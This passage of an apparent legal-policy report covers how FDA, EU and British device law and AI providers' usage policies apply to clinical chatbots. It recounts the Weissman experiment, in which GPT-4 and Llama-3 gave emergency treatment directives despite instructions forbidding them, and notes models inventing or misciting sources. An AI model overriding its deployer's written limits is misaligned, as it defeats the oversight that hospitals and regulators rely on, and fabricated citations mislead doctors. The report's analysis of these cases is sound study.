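The guidance does not mention language models. Whether the FDA would treat one as a device depends largely on what counts as the "basis" of a recommendation. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, argues that the basis of a language model's answer is a sequence of probability calculations that no doctor can meaningfully inspect. If the doctor asks for an explanation, the model generates more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer. A good record of correct answers does not solve this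 problem either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that accuracy and consistency are misleading signs of whether a model's stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning.

The FDA's wording better supports a looser view. The agency accepts machine learning as a method, allows proprietary algorithms and wants a description that the intended user can understand. It does not require clinicians to trace every computation. On this view, a chatbot that recommended less insulin in kidney failure could satisfy the criterion by linking to the relevant guideline and explaining how it applied to the patient. The doctor would check the advice against the guideline and would not need to know how the model produced it.

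That works only if the citation is sound. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* points out that a model may invent a source or cite a real one that does not support the claim, and that the doctor will not notice the second error without reading the source. Even an accurate citation can come with advice that is too firm. Guideline panels label some recommendations as weak because the evidence is poor or patients' preferences differ. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* warns that language models may present these as definitive advice.

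Even under the looser view, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot would struggle with most of the items on the FDA's list. It could name clinicians as its users, but its patient population would be everyone. It could not specify the required inputs, because doctors type whatever they think is relevant. Providers of the leading commercial models publish little about their training data, so a doctor cannot judge whether older patients with kidney failure are well represented. A benchmark score and a general description of the training data are unlikely to be enough if 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites are not.

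Some of these gaps come from providers' choices, and developers could close them. *MeditronFO* (2026), for example, presents an auditable pipeline for clinical language models. A provider could also test its model on specific patient groups and publish the results.

Confidential disclosure to the FDA would help less. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the agency proposed that developers of underlying models could voluntarily send it information, which it would keep confidential. Reviewers could use this information when they assess a device built on the model, according to a lawyer in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026). Submitting it would not authorize the model for any use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). It would also not help software meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician would never see the information.

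The most promising candidate is a narrow product built on a general-purpose model. A software company that limited the model to finding and quoting kidney guidelines for hospital doctors could plausibly supply everything on the list, provided the model stayed within that limit.

### The Weissman experiment

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether written instructions could keep a model within the non-device criteria. The study used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Both models are long out of date, so the results do not measure current systems.

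The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in an outpatient office and that the FDA had not authorized it, because it did not meet the criteria for a device. It therefore had to limit itself to supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional, and its advice could not replace or direct that professional's judgment. The instructions listed a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an urgent, severe illness, as an example of a violation.

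Each model then received a question about preventive care, followed by one about an emergency. The five emergencies were cardiac arrest in cardiology, sepsis in family medicine, anaphylaxis in immunology, acute stroke in neurology and opioid overdose in psychiatry. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for 25 emergency answers per model. They then repeated everything with longer instructions that included 48 verbatim examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

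Both models' final answers on preventive care met the FDA's criteria for non-device decision support. With the shorter instructions, Llama-3 began to give device-like answers in one of five family medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, but quickly replaced them with a refusal.

In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like despite the instructions, meaning they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation. The 48 examples did not change either model's overall rate of device-like answers.

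The researchers then sent a plea for help, written as if from an intern who did not know what to do. GPT-4's rate fell to 80% with the shorter instructions and 68% with the longer ones. Llama-3's rates were 36% and 76%. Each figure is based on only 25 answers, so this pattern is hard to interpret, but the models clearly broke the rules even without a plea.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with the recommendations they list. Llama-3's include giving aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

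An answer scored as device-like is not necessarily harmful. GPT-4 recommended naloxone, the standard antidote, for the opioid overdose. The study counted such advice as a violation, so a fully compliant model would have withheld it. The experiment therefore tested compliance with a regulatory limit in the situations where compliance was least desirable. The 2026 guidance would probably not change the scores much, because software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion.

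No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. They may follow such instructions more reliably, or they too may put an urgent request for help ahead of a regulatory rule.

### Device-like answers and the maker's intent

In the experiment, the output exceeded the written limit, so a hospital that tells its chatbot to offer only options cannot assume that it will do so in an emergency. Weissman and colleagues conclude that developers need better ways to hold a model to an approved indication. They also suggest that regulators consider a new kind of authorization for "generalized" decision support not tied to one indication, though they admit that nobody knows how best to evaluate something so broad.

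Others argue that what a chatbot does should determine its legal status. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, apply this argument to chatbots that behave like therapists. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, contend that the intended use of ChatGPT Health already includes diagnosis from symptoms and want the FDA to intervene. ChatGPT Health is for consumers, so the exclusion for advice to professionals would not cover it.

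But all four criteria concern what the software is "intended" for, which under section 801.4 means the company's objective intent, not the content of every answer. In the experiment, the researchers wrote the instructions and posed the emergencies. OpenAI and Meta had not offered GPT-4 or Llama-3 as decision-support tools for an outpatient office. *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute where Weissman is a fellow, describes such models as likely to meet the device criteria if companies marketed them for clinical decisions.

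The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA not to apply the term "device" to software functions outside the statutory definition.

The reply is persuasive for the models in the experiment, because a device-like answer to a researcher's question is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2024. It is less persuasive for ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI offers for clinical work. If a provider knew that such a product regularly gave urgent treatment instructions, its written rule against them would be some evidence of its intent, but so would its decision to keep selling the product unchanged.

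## Intended purpose and disclaimers in European Union and British law

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose advice a clinician can check. In the EU, a program that analyzes a patient's data to help a doctor choose a treatment can be a medical device however clear its explanations are. Its classification depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it and, as the EU's highest court confirmed in July 2026, on what the product can actually do.

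### Intended purpose in the Medical Devices Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Devices Regulation, defines intended purpose in Article 2(12). It is the use that the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's continuing review of clinical data on the device. The FDA can use a wider set of evidence, because Section 801.4 also lets it consider the circumstances of a sale.

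A product is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for one of the medical purposes in Article 2(1). For disease, these are diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment and alleviation. The 1993 directive that the regulation replaced did not list prediction or prognosis, so software that only forecasts how a patient will fare is now more clearly covered.

The stated purpose also determines what the manufacturer must prove. The regulation defines performance as the device's ability to achieve that purpose, and the clinical evaluation must verify safety and performance when people use the device as intended. A company that sells an insulin calculator for all adults is therefore claiming that it is safe and effective for adults with failing kidneys, and should either support that claim or exclude those patients. The evidence may still be limited, because the regulation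 accepts data from studies of an equivalent device and from published clinical experience.

### What instructions for use must contain

Section 23.4 of Annex I to the European Union's regulation lists what a manufacturer must put in the instructions for use. The items that matter most for clinical software are:

- the intended purpose, with the indications, contraindications, patient groups and intended users clearly specified
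- the device's performance characteristics and, if it measures something, the accuracy claimed
- remaining risks, side effects, warnings and limitations of use
- any training or qualifications the user needs
- what to do if the device malfunctions or its performance changes in a way that may affect safety
- the date of the latest revision

A manufacturer with a website must publish the safety and performance information there and keep it current. Class I and IIa devices, the two lowest-risk classes, do not need instructions if people can use them safely without any.

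The annex also comes close to requiring a runtime notice, but only for lay users. Under section 22.3, a device for lay users must, where appropriate, warn them if it "has failed to provide a valid result". A glucose meter does this when it shows an error code instead of a number. The regulation does not require the same warning in devices for professionals. Lawmakers presumably expected doctors to recognize an implausible result, but a fluent wrong answer about insulin is harder to recognize than an implausible number.

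### How Rule 11 classifies software

Manufacturers can certify many class I devices themselves. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state. Under Rule 11, as the Johner Institute quotes it, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class III if those decisions may cause death or irreversible deterioration in health, and in class IIb if they may cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention.

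A wrong insulin rate can kill, so on a plain reading a chatbot sold for setting insulin infusions would be in class III. Under the EU's guidance on the rule, last revised in June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025), the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision and how ill the patient is, so a manufacturer might argue for class IIb. In either class the manufacturer would need a certificate before selling the product, whereas US developers decide for themselves whether the decision-support exclusion applies.

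The Johner Institute warns that Rule 11 could further weaken Europe's ability to innovate. The rule does place nearly all software that advises doctors above class I, including some whose mistakes would do little harm.

### Why warnings rank last

Section 4 of Annex I sets the order in which manufacturers must control risks. They must first eliminate or reduce a risk through safe design and manufacture. If some of the risk remains, they add protective measures, including alarms if necessary. Last, they provide warnings, contraindications and user training.

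The annex does not explain this order, but the reason is fairly clear. A warning on a help page protects a patient only if the doctor has read it and remembers it during treatment, whereas a safe design works even if the doctor has read nothing.

Manufacturers must also control the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so they cannot deal with a dangerous use just by forbidding it. If the maker of a medical documentation tool can foresee that doctors will ask the tool for insulin doses, the maker must consider blocking those requests before relying on an instruction not to make them.

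Glucommander's alert at 500 units an hour would count as a protective measure. A permanent line under a chatbot's replies saying that AI can make mistakes is only a warning. A notice that appears when a particular case looks unsafe is more like a protective measure if it withholds the answer until the doctor responds, and more like a warning if it is just another paragraph in a long reply.

This approach to risk assumes that the manufacturer starts with a purpose, works out what could go wrong and designs the product accordingly. The legal scholars Daria Onitiu, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that general-purpose models reverse this order, so that risk management means "walking backward". The model exists before anyone has chosen a medical use for it, so a company that wants to sell it to hospitals has to start from the model's abilities and work back to a purpose and its risks.

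Choosing a purpose after the model has been trained weakens safe design, the risk control that Annex I ranks highest. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model usually cannot redesign the model. It can filter the model's inputs and outputs and give it written instructions, but GPT-4 and Llama-3 often broke such instructions in the Weissman experiment. The problem is smaller for a developer that trains its own model for a single task, since it can choose the purpose before it chooses the data.

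### Snitem

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether software that helps doctors prescribe drugs is a medical device. France required such software to pass a national certification. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France objected that the state could not require this of software that already had a CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that a device meets EU requirements.

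The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), known as *Snitem*, held that software is a medical device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering in order to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses, even if it never acts on the patient's body. Software that only stores or transmits data, or only repeats the contraindications in a drug's own instructions, is not a device. The court also noted that general-purpose software does not become a device just because someone uses it in a healthcare setting.

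A chatbot can fall on either side of the line between reference software and a medical device within one conversation. If a doctor asks for a drug's listed contraindications, the chatbot does roughly what reference software does. If the doctor then adds that the patient is 70 and has kidney failure, and asks whether the dose is too high, the chatbot performs the function that made prescribing software a medical device.

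Under *Snitem*, manufacturers of software with both medical and non-medical functions may divide it into modules and put the CE marking only on those with a medical purpose, provided they identify where each module ends. This suits a hospital system with separate billing and prescribing screens. A general-purpose model has no such internal boundaries, so a developer would have to create them by building separate interfaces and restricting what each one can answer.

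### Diagramm Halbach

The July 2026 judgment, *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), concerned blank plastic wristbands on which staff could print a patient's name or a barcode. The German distributor Diagramm Halbach sold the wristbands, made by Zebra Technologies, to a nursing service in June 2023. Zebra cited statistics on medical errors in its advertising and said that the bands helped staff check the "five rights" of medication: the right patient, drug, dose, time and route. A German association against unfair competition sued because the distributor had not checked for a CE marking. A court in Bochum asked the CJEU whether the advertising gave the wristbands a medical purpose and, if so, whether that made them devices.

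The CJEU ruled on July 2 that the wristbands were not devices. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) sets out the two conditions a device must meet. The manufacturer's information must indicate a medical purpose, and the product must objectively be capable of performing a medical function.

The wristbands met neither condition. Advertising can help establish a product's purpose, but only the parts that describe how to use the product are decisive. Error statistics and general claims about patient safety are context that helps to sell it. Zebra had presented the bands only as a way to identify patients. As for function, the bands had no direct influence on diagnosis or treatment. A nameplate would identify a patient equally well, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026).

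Some law firms read the ruling as a warning to companies that play down a product's medical function. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) describes the function test as a corrective in both directions, which also stops manufacturers from escaping the regulation by not mentioning a medical purpose. Bird & Bird's *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device?* warns that companies cannot avoid the rules by calling a tool administrative if it objectively supports diagnosis.

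But if both conditions are necessary, a medical function without a medical purpose should not be enough. The court did not have to decide such a case, because the wristbands had no medical function. The firms' warning is still sound for most products, because the manufacturer's information has to be read as its recipients would understand it. A hospital that buys a tool with a button marked "suggest diagnoses" will understand that the tool is meant to suggest diagnoses, even if the brochure describes it differently.

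### A chatbot labeled "not for diagnosis"

Suppose a company sells a chatbot in the EU with the label "not for diagnosis", but the chatbot names a likely disease whenever a doctor describes a patient. The chatbot can perform a medical function, so its regulatory status depends on the purpose stated in the company's materials.

If the company tells doctors on its website that the chatbot helps them reason through differentials, as OpenAI does in a help article for its US product for clinicians, the chatbot would very probably be a device despite its label. The statement describes a medical use, and Article 2(12) counts promotional statements as well as labels.

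If the company instead sells the chatbot to the general public for writing, coding and answering questions, and makes no medical claims, the label is consistent with everything else the company has published. *Snitem*'s remark about general-purpose software then supports the company's position, even if thousands of doctors use the chatbot for diagnosis. EU law may be more lenient than US law on this point, because the FDA treated a product's function as evidence of intent in its letter to WHOOP.

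Benchmark scores are a harder case. A company that makes no other medical claim might still announce that its model beats doctors at diagnosing difficult cases. After *Diagramm Halbach*, the company could argue that the score is context, like Zebra's error statistics. The comparison is not very convincing, because Zebra's figures described hospitals in general, while the score describes the product's own performance. A court could reasonably read the score as an invitation to use the chatbot for diagnosis.

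The ruling also leaves the status of configurable products open. The court noted that the wristbands were sold blank, and the possibility that a hospital would print on them later did not change their status. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* observes that this wording suggests a printed wristband might be different, but that the court did not explain how. Osborne Clarke lists multi-module software platforms among the products whose status is unresolved.

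A provider might compare its general-purpose model to a blank wristband, because the hospital gives the model a medical role by writing instructions for it, much as it would print on the wristband. The two differ in function, since the model can suggest a diagnosis of pneumonia on the day it is sold, and no printing would enable a wristband to do so. The comparison works better for intended purpose, because the hospital, not the provider, has chosen the medical use. In Sidley's own view, a blank or modular product can still be a device if the manufacturer designs or promotes it for a medical purpose that it could fulfill.

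### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds a second set of duties. Much like device law, it defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation, but it also includes the specific context and conditions of use. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. An example would be a doctor asking a documentation tool about insulin.

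The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a third-party assessment. Taylor Wessing explains that most AI devices are high-risk because Rule 11 puts most clinical software in class IIa or above. Some self-certified class I devices are not high-risk.

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system is to be used. This requirement is closer to a competence boundary than anything in the Medical Devices Regulation's list. To meet it, the maker of an insulin adviser would almost certainly have to address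 kidney failure, unless "where appropriate" turns out to allow broad exceptions.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A statement telling doctors that they remain responsible for all decisions would not satisfy Article 14, because it does not help them notice when the system is wrong.

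#### When a deployer becomes a provider

A hospital can take on a provider's duties without building a model. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, and this rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. A hospital that set up a general chatbot as an insulin adviser could therefore become responsible for its instructions, risk management and human oversight.

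The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A "no medical use" clause can thus protect the provider while leaving a hospital that ignores it with less information about the model. Providers therefore have a reason to write such a clause even if they do not expect customers to obey it.

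#### What model providers must tell developers

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Annex XII sets the minimum content of the documentation. This includes the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system developers can integrate it into, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include accuracy in medicine, either overall or for particular groups of patients. The documentation goes to developers, so a doctor who uses a chatbot directly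 has no right to see it under this article.

A company building an insulin adviser could use such a document to check whether the provider's policy allows the product, but it would learn little about how well the model accounts for kidney failure and would have to test that itself.

### The 2026 Omnibus and the proposed device reform

The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2027, but the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on July 24, 2026. The law moves the date to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education. The European Parliament passed the amended text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised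 rules on artificial intelligence*.

The delay covers Articles 13, 14 and 25. The duty to document general-purpose models under Article 53 has applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Some devices will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear how this will work for a product whose underlying language model changes every few months. Replacing the model would seem to be a significant change, in which case a company could keep its exemption only by keeping an aging model.

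The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". An AI feature that only assists users or improves a device's efficiency no longer makes the device high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This exemption might cover a chat window that explains an infusion pump's menus, but it would not cover one that proposes the infusion rate.

Device manufacturers had wanted to deal with a single law. The European Parliament at one stage proposed applying the AI Act to devices mainly through device legislation, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules, while letting the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. In December 2025 the Commission had separately proposed a reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, that would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited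 extent. At the end of July 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke still described revisions of the device regulation as pending. Until the reform becomes law, manufacturers have to plan for both sets of rules.

### OpenEvidence's withdrawal

OpenEvidence left the EU in April 2026, before any of this was settled. The AI Act may have contributed, since a company might leave early to avoid preparing for the Act's duties for high-risk systems. But those duties did not apply at the time, and the ones for medical devices were more than a year away even under the old timetable.

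The Medical Devices Regulation, by contrast, already applied in full to new software. A service that finds and summarizes studies resembles the reference software in *Snitem*. Once it answers questions about how to treat a particular patient, it resembles the prescribing software, and Rule 11 would require a notified body's certificate. Device law was therefore the more immediate obstacle, with the AI Act due to add further requirements later. Neither law explains why one company left while general-purpose chatbots, which answer many of the same questions, stayed. Part of the reason may be that the company made its product for doctors, while the chatbots are general products that doctors happen to use.

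### British device law and ambient voice products

Great Britain still uses the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow the EU's older directives, while Northern Ireland applies the EU's current regulation. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The British definition of intended purpose refers to the labeling, instructions and promotional material but, unlike the EU definition, does not mention the clinical evaluation.

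Britain also classifies software more leniently than the European Union does. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is in class IIa, which requires outside certification, and much of the rest is in class I. Software allows direct diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis itself or provides decisive information for one, or if its manufacturer claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. Software that gives advice on insulin but does not diagnose might therefore be in class I in Britain and class III in the European Union.

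In July 2026 the MHRA applied these rules to software that listens to consultations and writes them up, often using a general-purpose language model. Under its *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not show that a product is not a medical device if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations and online advertisements. The MHRA also calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction", in line with the EU's order of priority.

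Of the guidance's nine examples, these are the most useful for locating the boundary:

| Product | Medical device? | The MHRA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes a consultation for the clinician to review and edit | No | It adds nothing beyond what the clinician and patient discussed |
| Suggests billing or record codes for conditions named aloud | No | It matches stated terms and deduces nothing |
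| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, and a warning that they do not replace traditional methods | Yes | The interface highlights a diagnostic feature, despite the disclaimers |
| Only summarizes, but the company claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes | The claim gives it a medical purpose |
| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's confirmation | Yes | It makes and carries out clinical decisions |

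British and EU law differ on the product that only summarizes but that its maker claims can guide diagnosis. The MHRA treats it as a device because of the claim alone, although it works exactly like the scribe in the first row. Under *Diagramm Halbach*, it would probably not be a device, because it cannot perform the medical function its maker advertises.

The guidance also covers scribes that go beyond their purpose on their own, for instance by adding a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. These unintended outputs alone do not give the product a new intended purpose, but the manufacturer should still design it to behave consistently with its stated purpose and consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way it is presented. For a British version of the "not for diagnosis" chatbot, an occasional diagnosis would be a design fault. If it diagnosed patients every day and the company knew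 that its customers relied on this, the label would be much harder to defend. Some of the clinical incidents discussed later began with scribes adding things that nobody said.

### The AI Airlock workshop

On February 5, 2026, five months before the guidance came out, the MHRA held a workshop on intended purpose as part of the AI Airlock, its program for testing how to regulate AI devices. Delegates from industry, the National Health Service, universities and patient groups discussed two products based on language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views and is not the agency's policy.

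TORTUS turns consultations into transcripts, notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a class I device, and delegates discussed at what point it would move from documentation to decision support. A product limited to these tasks might not count as a device under the July guidance. Delegates also worried about what they called a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking the notes because the notes are usually right. All the non-device examples in the guidance depend on review by a clinician, which becomes less reliable as the product improves.

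Numan, a digital healthcare company, presents its health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool. It planned to have Nu explain customers' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted a person's own medical data or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They could not say whether telling someone "you are anemic" is a diagnosis if "you have low iron" is not.

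They tried to draw a line based on wording. In their view, "You have this disease" suggests that the product is a medical device, while "You may have this disease" does not and leaves the decision with the user. This is a poor test. A developer could pass it by adding "may", and a frightened patient may not notice the difference. It also conflicts with the MHRA's existing position, quoted in the same report, that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson.

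The delegates thought a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient, and that a product's actual functions and risks should determine whether it is a medical device. They wanted manufacturers to build in technical limits, such as restricting answers to predefined uses, switching off diagnostic output in nonclinical tools, or telling users to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk. They also advised against names like "Clinical Companion" for products without a clinical purpose.

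Delegates proposed a "Disqualification Statement" for products just outside device law. The company would publish its reasons for believing that the product is not a device and explain how it prevents the product from gradually taking on medical functions. For a general-purpose chatbot, this would be the nearest British equivalent of an intended-use statement, and outsiders could compare it with the company's advertising. But the company would not have to report how well the chatbot handles insulin or any other topic, and the MHRA could not enforce the statement because the agency's powers cover only devices.

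The delegates also saw a problem with their own advice. If a regulated product refuses questions outside its validated purpose, its users may take those questions to a general-purpose chatbot that answers them. A doctor whose hospital tool declines to discuss insulin in kidney failure, for example, can open ChatGPT on a phone in a few seconds. The restriction therefore may not make patients safer, even though it makes the product safer. Delegates recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, which would remove the incentive to switch. It would also remove a source of information that many people evidently find useful, and the workshop produced no evidence on which effect would be larger.

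## What providers of general-purpose models say about medical use

A doctor who uses ChatGPT at work has agreed to rules on medical use, probably without reading them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google state their positions on medical use in four kinds of document. Usage policies state what customers may do, and service terms form part of the contract for particular products. Product and help pages explain what a product is for, and model cards summarize how developers built and tested a model. These documents sometimes conflict, even within one company.

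### Usage policies

OpenAI's policy update of October 29, 2025 barred the use of its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The rule restricted what users did with the service, not what the model could answer, but some people took it to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* reported the company's reply that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT would still help people understand health information.

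Read literally, the 2025 wording covered a patient who asked ChatGPT whether to change their own insulin dose. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026 and is narrower. It bars "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. In its changelog entry for the revision, OpenAI mentions clearer requirements for high-stakes uses but not this narrowing.

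OpenAI also broadened its rule on human review. Its *Usage policies* (2025) required human review before customers automated high-stakes medical decisions. The 2026 version requires it for high-stakes "actions", which include decisions, submissions and any other step that materially affects a person's safety.

The doctor treating the 70-year-old with kidney failure complies with both versions, being the licensed professional. A hospital could also build an insulin adviser for its doctors, but it could not let the software change an infusion rate without human review. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement", so it is unclear whether a doctor's approval of 50 doses at once would qualify.

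Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. Its current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy's high-risk medical recommendations include diagnosing a condition; starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment; and interpreting symptoms or test results for triage. The policy expressly includes medication doses.

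When Claude is used for such a recommendation, a qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, must meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone relies on it. That person remains responsible for it. The patient must also be clearly told that AI helped produce the advice or decision. A doctor who asks Claude for an insulin rate and checks the answer meets the first requirement. The doctor apparently must also tell the patient, but a doctor who has never read the policy is unlikely to do so. Anthropic exempts internal research and analysis that is not the final recommendation, so a doctor who treats Claude's answer as one input among several might not have to tell the patient.

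If Claude's output controls an infusion pump without human approval, a qualified person must also be able to stop the pump at any time, and the pump or a separate controller must enforce the dose limits whatever dose the model outputs. This would count as a protective measure, not a warning, in the EU's order of risk controls.

Anthropic has changed the scope of these requirements more than once. In *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), it introduced the high-risk category for software that used its models and affected healthcare decisions. In *Usage policy update* (2025), it explained that the requirements applied when a model's outputs were consumer-facing and "not for business to business interactions". That seemed to exempt a company selling Claude-based insulin software to hospitals, but the exemption was debatable because the clause preserved by ConductAtlas covered decisions "directly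 affecting individuals or consumers", and an insulin infusion affects the patient. The current policy has no consumer-facing limit and applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, so a hospital supplier that still relies on the 2025 clarification is probably violating it.

Google has a separate policy for MedGemma, a family of downloadable models that it built on its general-purpose Gemma 3 and trained on medical text and images. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine, misleading claims of health expertise, and automated healthcare decisions that affect a person's rights or well-being.

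### Terms for health products

OpenAI says in Section 9 of its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, that it does not intend any of its services for diagnosing or treating a health condition. It makes customers responsible for complying with the law if they use the services in healthcare. The section makes no exception for the products OpenAI sells to hospitals.

Section 3(c) adds restrictions for ChatGPT for Healthcare. Users must verify the information it provides and exercise independent professional judgment, "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use it to analyze medical images or patterns and signals from measuring equipment and laboratory test devices, such as ECG waveforms and genomic sequences.

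These restrictions closely follow the FDA's criteria for decision-support software that is not a device. The first criterion excludes images and signals, and the wording on reliance comes from the fourth. OpenAI therefore probably chose the restrictions to keep the product outside device law. The terms leave questions about insulin unrestricted, but they contain no evidence that the model answers those questions better than it reads ECGs. The fourth criterion requires the software to enable a doctor to review the basis of its advice, whereas OpenAI's clause on reliance instead instructs the doctor to carry out that review.

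The restrictions name only ChatGPT for Healthcare, so their ban on ECG waveforms does not cover a doctor using a free ChatGPT for Clinicians account, even for the same patient's tracing.

A hospital that sends OpenAI protected health information also signs a healthcare addendum. The November 2024 version required customers to test the services for accuracy in their own use cases and ensure that only trained people with the necessary licenses used them for healthcare. A software company that passed outputs on to a hospital had to disclose the outputs' limitations. The addendum also stated that the services were not intended to be used in a way that constituted a medical device. It capped OpenAI's total liability under the addendum at the greater of $1 million and three times the customer's payments over 12 months.

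The hospital therefore had to find out whether ChatGPT gave safe advice on insulin doses for patients with kidney failure. OpenAI's current usage policies slightly complicate that task because they bar "unsolicited safety testing" but allow model evaluation and benchmarking. OpenAI presumably does not mean to stop a hospital from checking insulin doses, but it has not explained how it distinguishes the testing it bars from the evaluation it allows.

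Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) prohibits any use of MedGemma that could lead a regulator to deem Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device. Developers who distribute the model or a version of it must seek authorization themselves where the law requires it. Google may end the agreement if it reasonably concludes that a developer's use is likely to lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer, and the developer must then delete every copy. A clinic could therefore lose a tool because of Google's legal exposure, even if the tool worked well.

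The strictest wording is in a 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. It bars developers who build on the Gemini models from using the service in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or in any way that a medical device regulator oversees. A company therefore could not build an insulin adviser on the service, even if a doctor approved every dose. Google may have changed the terms since then, and they do not govern the Gemini app that doctors can open on their phones.

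### Product and help pages

OpenAI launched its consumer health product in January 2026 and stated in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI also invited people to connect their medical records and ask about recent test results. Information Age reported in *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* that the marketing showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. Axios observed in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the features formalized what many people already did with the chatbot.

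The current version of ChatGPT's health feature is for consumers in the United States. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that the feature can compare a new test result with earlier ones and send an update when it detects a new trend in a person's Apple Health data. OpenAI still excludes diagnosis and treatment from the feature's intended use. Unprompted updates are harder to reconcile with that exclusion than answers are, because a person who receives one may reasonably take it as a sign that something is wrong.

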